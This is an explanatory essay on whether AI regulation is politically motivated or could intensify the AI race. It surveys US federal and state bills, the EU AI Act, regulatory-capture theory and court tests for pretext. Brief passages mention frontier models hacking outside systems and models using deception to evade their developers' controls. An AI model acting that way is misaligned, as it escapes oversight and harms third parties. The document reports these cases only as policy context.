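# Is AI Regulation Politically Motivated, and Can It Worsen the Race It Is Meant to Slow?

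## The two criticisms of AI regulation and the rules they concern

AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders and agreements that governments use to set conditions on how companies build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current argument concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Supporters think that advanced models could cause mass casualties or escape human control, and that companies will not guard against this well enough unless the law requires it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other groups argued in an open letter to the US Senate that voluntary agreements will keep falling short without binding federal standards.

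Opponents of AI regulation often object to the cost or drafting of a particular rule. They also make two more fundamental criticisms. The first is that the rules serve political, commercial or national goals in the name of safety. The second is that a rule can increase the danger it is meant to reduce, because it slows careful developers and lets careless ones take the lead.

### What the critics argue

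The criticism about motives applies when a politician or company justifies a rule on safety grounds, but the rule would also bring its backers something else, such as votes, protection from competitors or an advantage for domestic industry. Critics argue that this gain explains the rule better than the danger does, so the public should not take the safety case at face value.

Nearly every law benefits somebody, so the charge of political motivation depends mostly on the claim that the gain explains the rule better than safety does. The European Commission, for instance, writes on its *AI Act* page that the law addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". Global leadership is a side goal, an aim other than safety, which the Commission states openly. A critic who alleges a pretext makes the further claim that safety did not motivate the people who made the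 rule.

In the United States this charge comes mainly from people who want less regulation. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reported that allies of President Trump, including Silicon Valley venture capitalists, see the labs' safety warnings as "a cynical ploy" by dominant companies to lock in favourable rules. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic truly think the frontier is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without using Washington to force competitors to do the same. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with him.

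Sacks suspects the labs of wanting too much regulation, but safety advocates suspect them of wanting too little. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

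The criticism about effects does not depend on anyone's motives. Complying with a rule takes time and staff, so it slows the developers the rule covers but not those abroad or otherwise outside its scope. The lost-lead argument is that total risk rises if the lead then passes to a less careful developer. A milder version is that the time lost to a rule can outweigh the safety gained, even if no rival is careless.

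Trump supplied the main premise of the lost-lead argument in September 2026, when he dismissed new safety warnings by saying, as Basu reported, "Whoever wins AI wins." A milder version of this argument is common among officials and lawyers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the federal government's opposition to state AI laws to concern that overregulation discourages development. In Europe, the legal commentator Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act overregulates and demands too much of the systems it classes as high-risk.

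### What people mean by an AI race

An AI race is a contest in which each developer tries to reach a given capability before the others, because being first seems to be worth much more than being second. Companies compete for customers, investment and sought-after researchers. States, above all the United States and China, compete for economic and military power, and governments come to treat domestic companies as national assets. Basu sums up the Trump administration's doctrine as building faster, regulating less and beating China. A rule can affect the two contests differently. For example, a rule that slows every American company by three months leaves the order among them roughly the same, but may shrink their lead over Chinese developers.

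Racing may lead companies to skip safety work because that work takes time a rival can use. Suppose two companies each have a model nearly ready, and thorough testing would take either of them two months. If both test, neither loses ground, but if only one does, the other launches first and takes the customers. Each may therefore cut its testing short, even though both would prefer that both tested. Game theorists have built formal models of this pattern. It is harder to establish how often it happens in practice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reported behaviour fits the race argument, but executives can ignore a warning for reasons other than haste.

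### Either criticism can be right without the other

A legislator who sincerely fears that AI will help someone make a biological weapon might get a law passed that requires six months of testing by companies in one country. If a less careful company elsewhere uses those six months to pull ahead, the law has done harm even though nobody acted in bad faith. A large company might lobby for compulsory outside audits because it already pays for them and its smaller competitors cannot afford to. Its motive is commercial, but an auditor may still catch a dangerous model before release. Lobbying records therefore cannot show whether a rule is harmful, nor can a measured loss of lead show that the rule's makers were insincere.

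The two criticisms can conflict. Sacks treats the labs' failure to slow down alone as a sign that they do not mean what they say. But if the lost-lead argument is right, a sincere lab might also refuse to slow down alone, because others would take the lead, and might therefore want a rule that binds everyone. Many people in the industry have asked for this kind of coordination. According to Representative Whitesides, who is backing a bill to monitor AI systems that improve themselves, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories, who included chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The labs may still be acting out of self-interest, but their reluctance to slow down alone is weak evidence of it.

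### The kinds of rule at issue

"Regulation" covers rules that work in quite different ways, and the criticisms apply to some of them with much more force than to others.

Some rules forbid particular uses of AI, whatever the underlying model. In 2026, for example, the EU expanded its restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as Philip Haynes explains in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Such bans hardly affect how fast anyone can train a more capable model, so the lost-lead argument barely applies to them.

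Transparency and incident-reporting rules require developers to disclose how they manage risk and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. California's SB 53 is the leading example. Before it passed, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bill as part of a shift among state legislators from liability towards disclosure, after the controversy over an earlier California proposal, SB 1047. Under the bill, developers would have to publish documents explaining how they assess and reduce risks and how they secure their models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of an incident cover actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also cases where a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls.

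Testing before release goes further because it can delay a launch. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an executive order Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

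Under a licensing rule, by contrast, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would set up such a system. In practice, the distinction between testing and licensing has already become less clear. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Outsiders have had trouble judging who is right because the administration finalised its testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished a month later, and *The Many Open Questions*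 (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

Limits on the pace of development apply earlier still, because they restrict the growth of capabilities. The draft SAFE AI Act in the House would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to keep that growth within set bounds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further by pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. The lost-lead argument applies most directly to such rules because they are meant to slow developers.

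Export controls are meant to slow AI development in other countries. The United States restricts the sale to China of the advanced chips that developers need to train and run large models. A government that worries about losing the lead can therefore favour export controls while opposing rules on its own companies. How well the controls work depends on how well officials can enforce them. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang testified that he had been unaware of any diversion.

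### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws, and only part of it applies so far. It sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the remaining rules since 2 August 2026, when enforcement also began. The prohibitions that the EU added this year took effect on 2 December.

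The rules Raposo finds excessive, those for high-risk systems, do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards. Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has merely given itself more time.

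California's SB 53 is law, and the state is now working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists choices that officials face early on, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks must be, and how to sort information about incidents. The law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The report presents this approach as a way to avoid two risks, entrenching bad policy by legislating too early and leaving people exposed by waiting. New York's RAISE Act, also now law, and a framework in Illinois follow a similar model.

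Congress has passed no comparable statute. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Since then legislators have raised their ambitions. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that were on the table on 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they leave to the companies:

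- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, to test models before the companies deploy them even internally. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

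The July version of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), since revised, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

None of the three looks close to passing. Only SAFE, which is still a discussion draft, has backers from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues call the delay SAFE's biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January must be reintroduced. Trump could also veto any bill that passes.

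Besides export controls and the testing framework, the United States has only a promise at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into outside systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent external auditor should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company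 fixes the problems they find.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its text allows that governments may one day write the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". It may not have changed much at first. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the signatories already followed several of the practices the accord recommends.

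It also set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have set minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have had a board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

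## What it means for a rule to be politically motivated

People who call a rule politically motivated can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The simplest political motive is party advantage. A government might ban AI-generated campaign videos a month before an election because its opponents use more of them. Other critics mean an ideological motive, where officials use a rule to promote or suppress certain views, for example by telling companies how their chatbots should discuss immigration. Those officials may gain neither votes nor money, and may sincerely believe they are correcting a bias.

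A rule can also protect domestic industry, even if it never mentions foreign companies. A government could, for instance, accept safety certificates only from laboratories on its own territory. A rule can instead favour an organised interest, such as a company, trade association or union, often over its rivals in the same country. Regulatory capture occurs when such a group shapes rules or regulators for its own benefit and against the public interest.

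Lastly, a regulator may want more power, whether staff, budget or authority over more companies. This complaint is different from capture because industry may dislike such growth as much as anyone, although critics sometimes make both complaints about the same agency.

### Honest disagreement and mixed motives

A rule can rest on a contested value judgement without being political in any of these senses. Suppose two legislators agree that a testing requirement would delay new AI products by three months and slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but only one thinks the delay is worthwhile. They disagree about how much safety is worth, and neither is hiding anything.

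Mixed motives are harder to judge. A legislator may sincerely fear AI-assisted attacks and also welcome the jobs a new testing centre would bring to her district. One test is whether she would have backed the rule for the safety reason alone. If so, the jobs are a side goal, but if the safety reason made no difference to her, it is a pretext. Many cases fall in between, with the legislator needing both reasons to back the rule.

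The US Supreme Court considered a question of this kind in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a challenge to a law that would shut TikTok out of the United States unless the app's American operation left Chinese control. The government justified the law by arguing that China might obtain personal data on some 170 million American users and might secretly manipulate what they saw. TikTok argued that the worry about manipulation concerned the content of speech, and that Congress would not have passed the law without that worry. But the Court thought the record supported the conclusion that Congress would have acted over the data alone, partly because the House report on the bill dealt overwhelmingly with data collection. The Court said it was not setting a general standard for laws with mixed justifications, though it effectively did, according to a commentary in the ABA Journal.

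### Why governments regulate

According to the public-interest theory, governments regulate to protect the public where markets fail to do so. For instance, an AI developer would suffer only part of the harm if its model helped somebody start an epidemic, so it may spend less on prevention than society would want. On this view, when a rule harms the public, the harm is either a tradeoff for some other social goal or the result of an occasional abuse of the system.

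The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out competitors, hold back substitutes (as butter producers would like to do with margarine) or fix prices. He expected established firms to prefer barriers to entry over cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. One of his examples was American oil import quotas, which he said cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as happy with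 $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with newcomers.

Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses so little. Divided among the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, $5 billion was about $25 each, hardly enough to justify a campaign. The oil companies had billions at stake and could offer a political party both votes and money. Stigler took part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson. A small group of producers can organise and share the costs of lobbying more easily than millions of consumers can (ProMarket, 2021).

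Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many trucks on farms allowed heavier trucks, and so did states with long average rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railways less. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators cared about road damage. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also tried to predict when states began to license 11 occupations, and conceded that the results "are not robust".

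A critical essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises a less absolute version of the argument by the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small innovator.

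Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added the sincere campaigners whom Stigler had largely left out. After joining a White House economic council in 1976, Yandle found that many regulators already knew quite a bit of economics, and that industry representatives sometimes feared losing the costly rules he wanted to remove. He explained this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they sell illegal liquor while the bars are shut. Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often where there is a serious public concern to address, as there was with alcohol.

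Yandle also considered regulators' self-interest. They want to avoid mistakes, enforcement work and angry legislators, so they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, even if these cost society more. A regulator with these motives may choose a crude rule without seeking more power or trying to do anyone a favour.

Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but it corrects a mistake that readers of Stigler's version could easily make. If profiteers and moral campaigners commonly support the same rules, finding a company behind a safety law is no reason to think the safety campaigners are insincere or wrong. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with long government experience, found the pattern everywhere, but which moral arguments won differed greatly between administrations.

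### Five tests for a side goal

Motives are hard to observe, so an outsider has to rely on indirect evidence. Five questions can help, though none is decisive alone.

A rule whose scope does not fit the risk its backers describe can be a sign of political motivation. Stigler reports that Texas and Louisiana limited trucks serving two or more railway stations to a payload of 7,000 pounds, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Both kinds of truck wear out the road equally, but only those running between stations competed with the railways, so the railways' interests explain the difference and road safety does not. A narrow scope alone is weaker evidence. When TikTok objected that Congress had left alone other apps that could collect just as much data, the Court answered that a government need not deal with a whole problem at once.

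One test is whether the rule treats like cases alike. If two models do equally well on a test of dangerous biological knowledge and only the foreign one needs approval, the rule's backers owe the public an explanation, and they may have a good one. In TikTok's case, the Supreme Court accepted that the app's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the sensitivity of its data justified singling it out.

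One test of whether a rule is politically motivated is whether its supporters would keep it if a rival party enforced it. Legislators who would trust only their own side with a licensing power may value control more than safety. But they may also reasonably fear that their opponents would abuse the power, in which case the problem is that the rule gives officials too much discretion.

One test of whether a rule is politically motivated is to ask who gains from it and whether a cheaper rule could have achieved the stated aim without that gain. The official purpose of the oil import quotas was national defence. Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served this purpose at lower cost, because the treasury would have received the profits that went to the industry. Choosing the costlier method is better evidence of a side goal than the fact that oil companies benefited. The gains may also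 go to unexpected firms. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input, against 3.8% for the largest, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

Earlier drafts of a rule and the messages of the people who wrote it can reveal whether the stated reason came before or after the decision. Outsiders seldom see much of this material unless somebody sues.

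### How courts look for pretext

Opponents of a citizenship question on the 2020 US census sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, had said he was adding the question because the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The government had to hand over more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The evidence showed that Ross began working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that voting rights were involved. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale".

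The director first sought a request from two bodies that do not enforce the Act, the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General directly. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question. The Court concluded that Ross's only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and let the matter go back to the Commerce Department for a better explanation. Five days later, the government announced that the census form would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

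The justices limited the ruling. Officials may take office with policies already in mind and then look for legal support. A court may not reject their stated reason just because they might also have had political or other unstated reasons.

The Court also found the choice itself reasonable. The Census Bureau had predicted that the question would lower response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1%. Ross thought the evidence inconclusive and judged that more complete data were worth the risk. The Court held that this was "value-laden decisionmaking" in which judges should not substitute their own view. It objected only to his account of his reasons.

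Justice Thomas dissented from the finding of pretext. He thought the evidence was weak and warned that political opponents can easily stir up controversy by alleging deceit and illicit motives. His warning applies more strongly to public debate, where critics rarely have thousands of internal documents to check.

Trade tribunals also look for pretext, but they rely more on how a government applies a rule. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets countries restrict trade where necessary to protect health, among other aims, but they must not apply such measures as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as "a disguised restriction on international trade". A World Trade Organization (WTO) guide, *Article XX General Exceptions*, traces these conditions to negotiations in 1946. The Netherlands, Belgium and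 Luxembourg had complained that governments often misused health provisions to indirectly protect domestic producers.

Early panels could be lenient. In 1982, a panel found that a US ban on Canadian tuna was not a disguised restriction, noting that the United States had publicly announced it as a trade measure. Canada objected that a public announcement should not be enough to prove that a restriction isn't disguised.

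The WTO's Appellate Body looked much more closely in a 1998 dispute over salmon, which it decided under a related agreement on health measures that uses the same phrase. Australia banned imports of ocean-caught Pacific salmon from Canada, citing the risk of fish disease, but admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, which the evidence suggested were at least as risky. The Appellate Body treated both the unjustified difference and its size as warning signals. Australia also lacked a proper risk assessment. A 1995 draft report had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions, and the final 1996 report reversed that advice without explaining why. The Appellate Body concluded from these signs together that the ban was a disguised restriction.

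It rejected one further sign, discrimination between salmon and other fish, because this repeated the point about unjustified differences. Critics of AI rules can make the same mistake when they complain that a law exempts one company, burdens its rivals and distorts the market, since all three complaints may describe a single fact.

### When a bad motive counts against a rule

Suppose that the tests do reveal a bad motive. Critics often go on to argue roughly as follows:

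1. The people who backed this rule wanted votes, profit or power.
2. A rule that people back for such reasons is a bad rule.
3. Therefore, this rule is bad.

The second premise is false because a rule's effects depend on its terms, how officials enforce it and how companies respond. Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits the genetic fallacy, and people can make the same mistake about laws. Bootleggers wanted Sunday closing, but it can still reduce drinking. If drinkers simply buy from the bootleggers, the law fails, and it would fail just as badly if only Baptists had supported it. In the census case, the Court expressly said it was not holding Ross's decision substantively invalid.

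Still, a bad motive can make a bad rule more likely, and this is worth knowing when outsiders cannot check the effects for themselves.

One such situation arises when the advocate supplies the facts. AI companies know more about their unreleased models than anyone else, so legislators often depend on what they report. Suppose a legislator thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If a disinterested tester flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, its warning should raise the legislator's estimate of danger from 50% to 80%. If a company that would profit from strict rules flags 90% of dangerous models but also 60% of safe ones, its warning should raise the estimate only to 60%. The company may well be right, but its warning is weaker evidence. Its motive hardly matters once independent testers have repeated its work.

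Motives also matter when officials have discretion over enforcement, because the public can then learn little from a neutral text about who will suffer. Yandle cites a study by Roger Faith, Donald Leavens and Robert Tollison, who found that the FTC was less likely to act against firms headquartered in the districts of its congressional overseers. Nobody could have predicted that pattern from the wording of the law, though it does not prove that anyone in Congress intervened.

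A similar problem arises when officials can widen a rule later. The TikTok law names TikTok and its parent company, but it also lets the president add other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary if he finds that they pose a significant threat to national security and follows a public notice process. The Court stressed that its approval covered only TikTok and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. When a law grants such powers, the motives of later officeholders may matter more than those of the legislators who passed it.

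### An invented licensing rule

An imaginary country requires a licence before a company may release any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The stated aim is to keep such models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Applicants must pay $20 million for safety tests, but companies with defence contracts are exempt. A new licensing office may refuse a licence "in the public interest" and lower the computing threshold without the legislature's approval. The governing party passed the law with support from biosecurity researchers and the country's three largest AI companies, all of which have defence contracts.

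The threshold fits the risk only loosely. Larger models tend to know more biology, but the law also covers big weather-forecasting models and misses small models trained specially on virus data. This looks more like crude drafting than a side goal, since regulators tend to like simple thresholds anyway.

The exemption for companies with defence contracts is harder to defend. A defence contract does not make a model less useful to a terrorist, so the law treats equally dangerous models differently. The exempt companies also gain a good deal, because they pay nothing for tests that would cost a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue $20 million, or 40% of its revenue. The government could have run the tests itself or scaled the fee to the size of the company.

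When a journalist asks the law's sponsors whether they would keep it under an opposition government, they say they would keep the tests but would not trust their opponents to define the public interest. Their answer counts against the vague power of refusal but not against the tests.

The law's first draft, from January, cited a biosecurity report from the previous year and contained no exemption, so the safety reason for the licence was probably sincere. The exemption appeared in March, a week after the three companies had met the minister, and nobody explained the change, so it was probably a favour to an organised interest. Even with the exemption, the law might stop a smaller company's dangerous model. The legislature could remove the exemption and keep the rest.

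Separately, a later government could abuse the office's power to lower the threshold, though there is no sign that anyone wrote that power in bad faith. The government could bring hundreds of harmless models under licence and then refuse licences to companies it disliked. The legislature could prevent much of this by requiring a vote on any new threshold and by replacing "the public interest" as the ground for refusal with a list of test results that justify it.

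## Partisan, ideological and trade goals in AI rules

Real rules are harder to judge than the invented licensing law because most have several aims and outsiders seldom see the drafts. In the United States, each party accuses the other of using AI rules to spread an ideology. The Trump administration also accuses the European Union of using its rules to hold back American companies. Reading the rules resolves much of these disputes, but it helps much less when the complaint is about how officials use their discretion.

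### Equity in Biden's 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, was the broadest federal policy on AI up to then. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions it assigned to over 50 federal bodies. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Brookings, he said that Biden's focus on equity had established "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology" and meant the end of AI development.

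The Biden administration's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) openly includes equity as a side goal, so that goal is not good evidence that safety was a pretext. The order lists eight principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure". The fourth commits the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights", and a whole section has nearly the same title. The order also states other side goals, such as American leadership in AI and a say for workers "including through collective bargaining", which would please the unions that usually support Biden's party.

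Defenders can also point out that the equity section mostly told agencies to apply laws that already existed. The Attorney General had to help other agencies enforce "existing Federal laws" against discrimination involving AI, and the housing department had to explain how the Fair Housing Act applies to software that screens tenants. Nothing in that section required a frontier developer to change its model's answers. The order's definition of dual-use foundation models, its term for the most dangerous models, refers to weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control but does not mention discrimination.

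Critics have a better case in two less prominent passages. The order defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as a search for problems "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs". It also set up a health care "AI safety program" to record clinical errors that harm people, "including through bias or discrimination". The second passage is easy to defend, because a diagnostic tool that misses more heart attacks in women than in men is unsafe in the ordinary sense. The first is more open to criticism, because an output can be discriminatory without injuring anyone.

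### Whether discrimination counts as safety

The two passages reflect a wider disagreement about what AI safety means, which *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) illustrates with two documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety problems that arise when a system is working normally. California's SB 1047 was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could be safe by one of these standards and unsafe by the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that groups with different aims can share without agreeing on a definition.

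People who favour the broad meaning argue that automated decisions already harm identifiable people, while catastrophes remain speculative. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether explicit deepfakes are not "existential" for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them. Wang distrusts the narrow meaning and thinks terms like "catastrophic risk" primarily serve particular commercial and political interests. So people on the left as well as the right allege a hidden agenda.

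The case for regulating security risks and fairness separately is mostly practical. Testers have to examine a model before its release to find out whether it can help somebody make a pathogen, but they need data on a bank's decisions to find out whether its software treats applicants fairly. Combining the two subjects in one law or order also exposes both to the same political fight. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the provisions on biological and cyber risks along with those on equity.

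People can hold either definition sincerely. Pretext is a plausible explanation only if a rule's backers win support by warning of epidemics and then write requirements that mostly concern something else.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado went further than Biden by putting duties on private companies. Its law, *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Developers and the businesses that used their systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The businesses would also have had to assess each system's impact every year, tell people when it was involved in a decision about them, and explain any unfavourable result.

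Trump used this law as his example of ideological regulation in his December order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that it might force companies to falsify their models' output to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. His quotation omits the word "unlawful", which comes immediately before that phrase in the statute's definition.

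The missing word matters because American law does not forbid every difference in outcomes. Suppose a hiring model recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for a warehouse job. Employment regulators have long treated a gap that large as a warning sign, but an employer can usually defend it by showing that the model measures something the job requires, such as the ability to lift heavy boxes. If the model measures that ability accurately, nobody needs to falsify its results. If it favors men only because the company used to hire men, correcting it would make it more accurate.

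Critics have a stronger argument about incentives. A company that cannot predict which gaps between groups a court would find unlawful may equalize its results to be safe, whether or not the original results were accurate. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive.

The law also contained an exception that is harder to defend. Using a system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" did not count as discrimination. The Justice Department (2026), which moved to join xAI's lawsuit, called this a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms and alleged that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The exception is narrower than that description suggests, because a university could have relied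 on it when using AI to find more applicants from an underrepresented group, but not when using AI to favour them for admission. Still, the legislators did have an ideological goal here, since the exception treats otherwise similar uses differently depending on whether they promote diversity.

Some of the law's doubters were Democrats. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Legislators first postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology. On 24 April, the Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to the law, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's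 *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

The legislature then replaced the law within two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. From January 2027, businesses must tell people when automated decision-making technology materially influences an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days, and the person can correct wrong data and request a human review.

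The new law leaves out the compulsory bias audits and the diversity exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). In the Colorado Senate Democrats' statement *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the law's sponsors argued that someone who loses a job or a home through automated technology deserves to know the criteria. Senate Minority Leader Lisa Frizell told CBS News that the 2024 law had driven some technology businesses away, but she praised the group that worked out its replacement. The lopsided votes suggest that support for telling people about automated decisions never depended on the diversity exception. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, though Polis had been asking them for changes for two years.

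The federal government still objected. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, released a proposed policy statement it had approved 2–0 (PPC Land, 2026). According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC thinks the revised law shares a flaw with the original, because AI companies could be liable for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause. But according to the legislature's summary, the new law only settles how developers and their customers divide fault in lawsuits that allege discrimination "under existing law". The diversity exception is gone, so the FTC is now close to objecting to ordinary discrimination law when it applies to AI developers.

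According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups also have practical complaints about the Colorado attorney general's draft AI rules. They have asked him to revisit the rules, which they think allow too little time to comply and may conflict with existing laws.

### Trump's orders on "woke AI" and state laws

In July 2025, Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, meaning that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, meaning that models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

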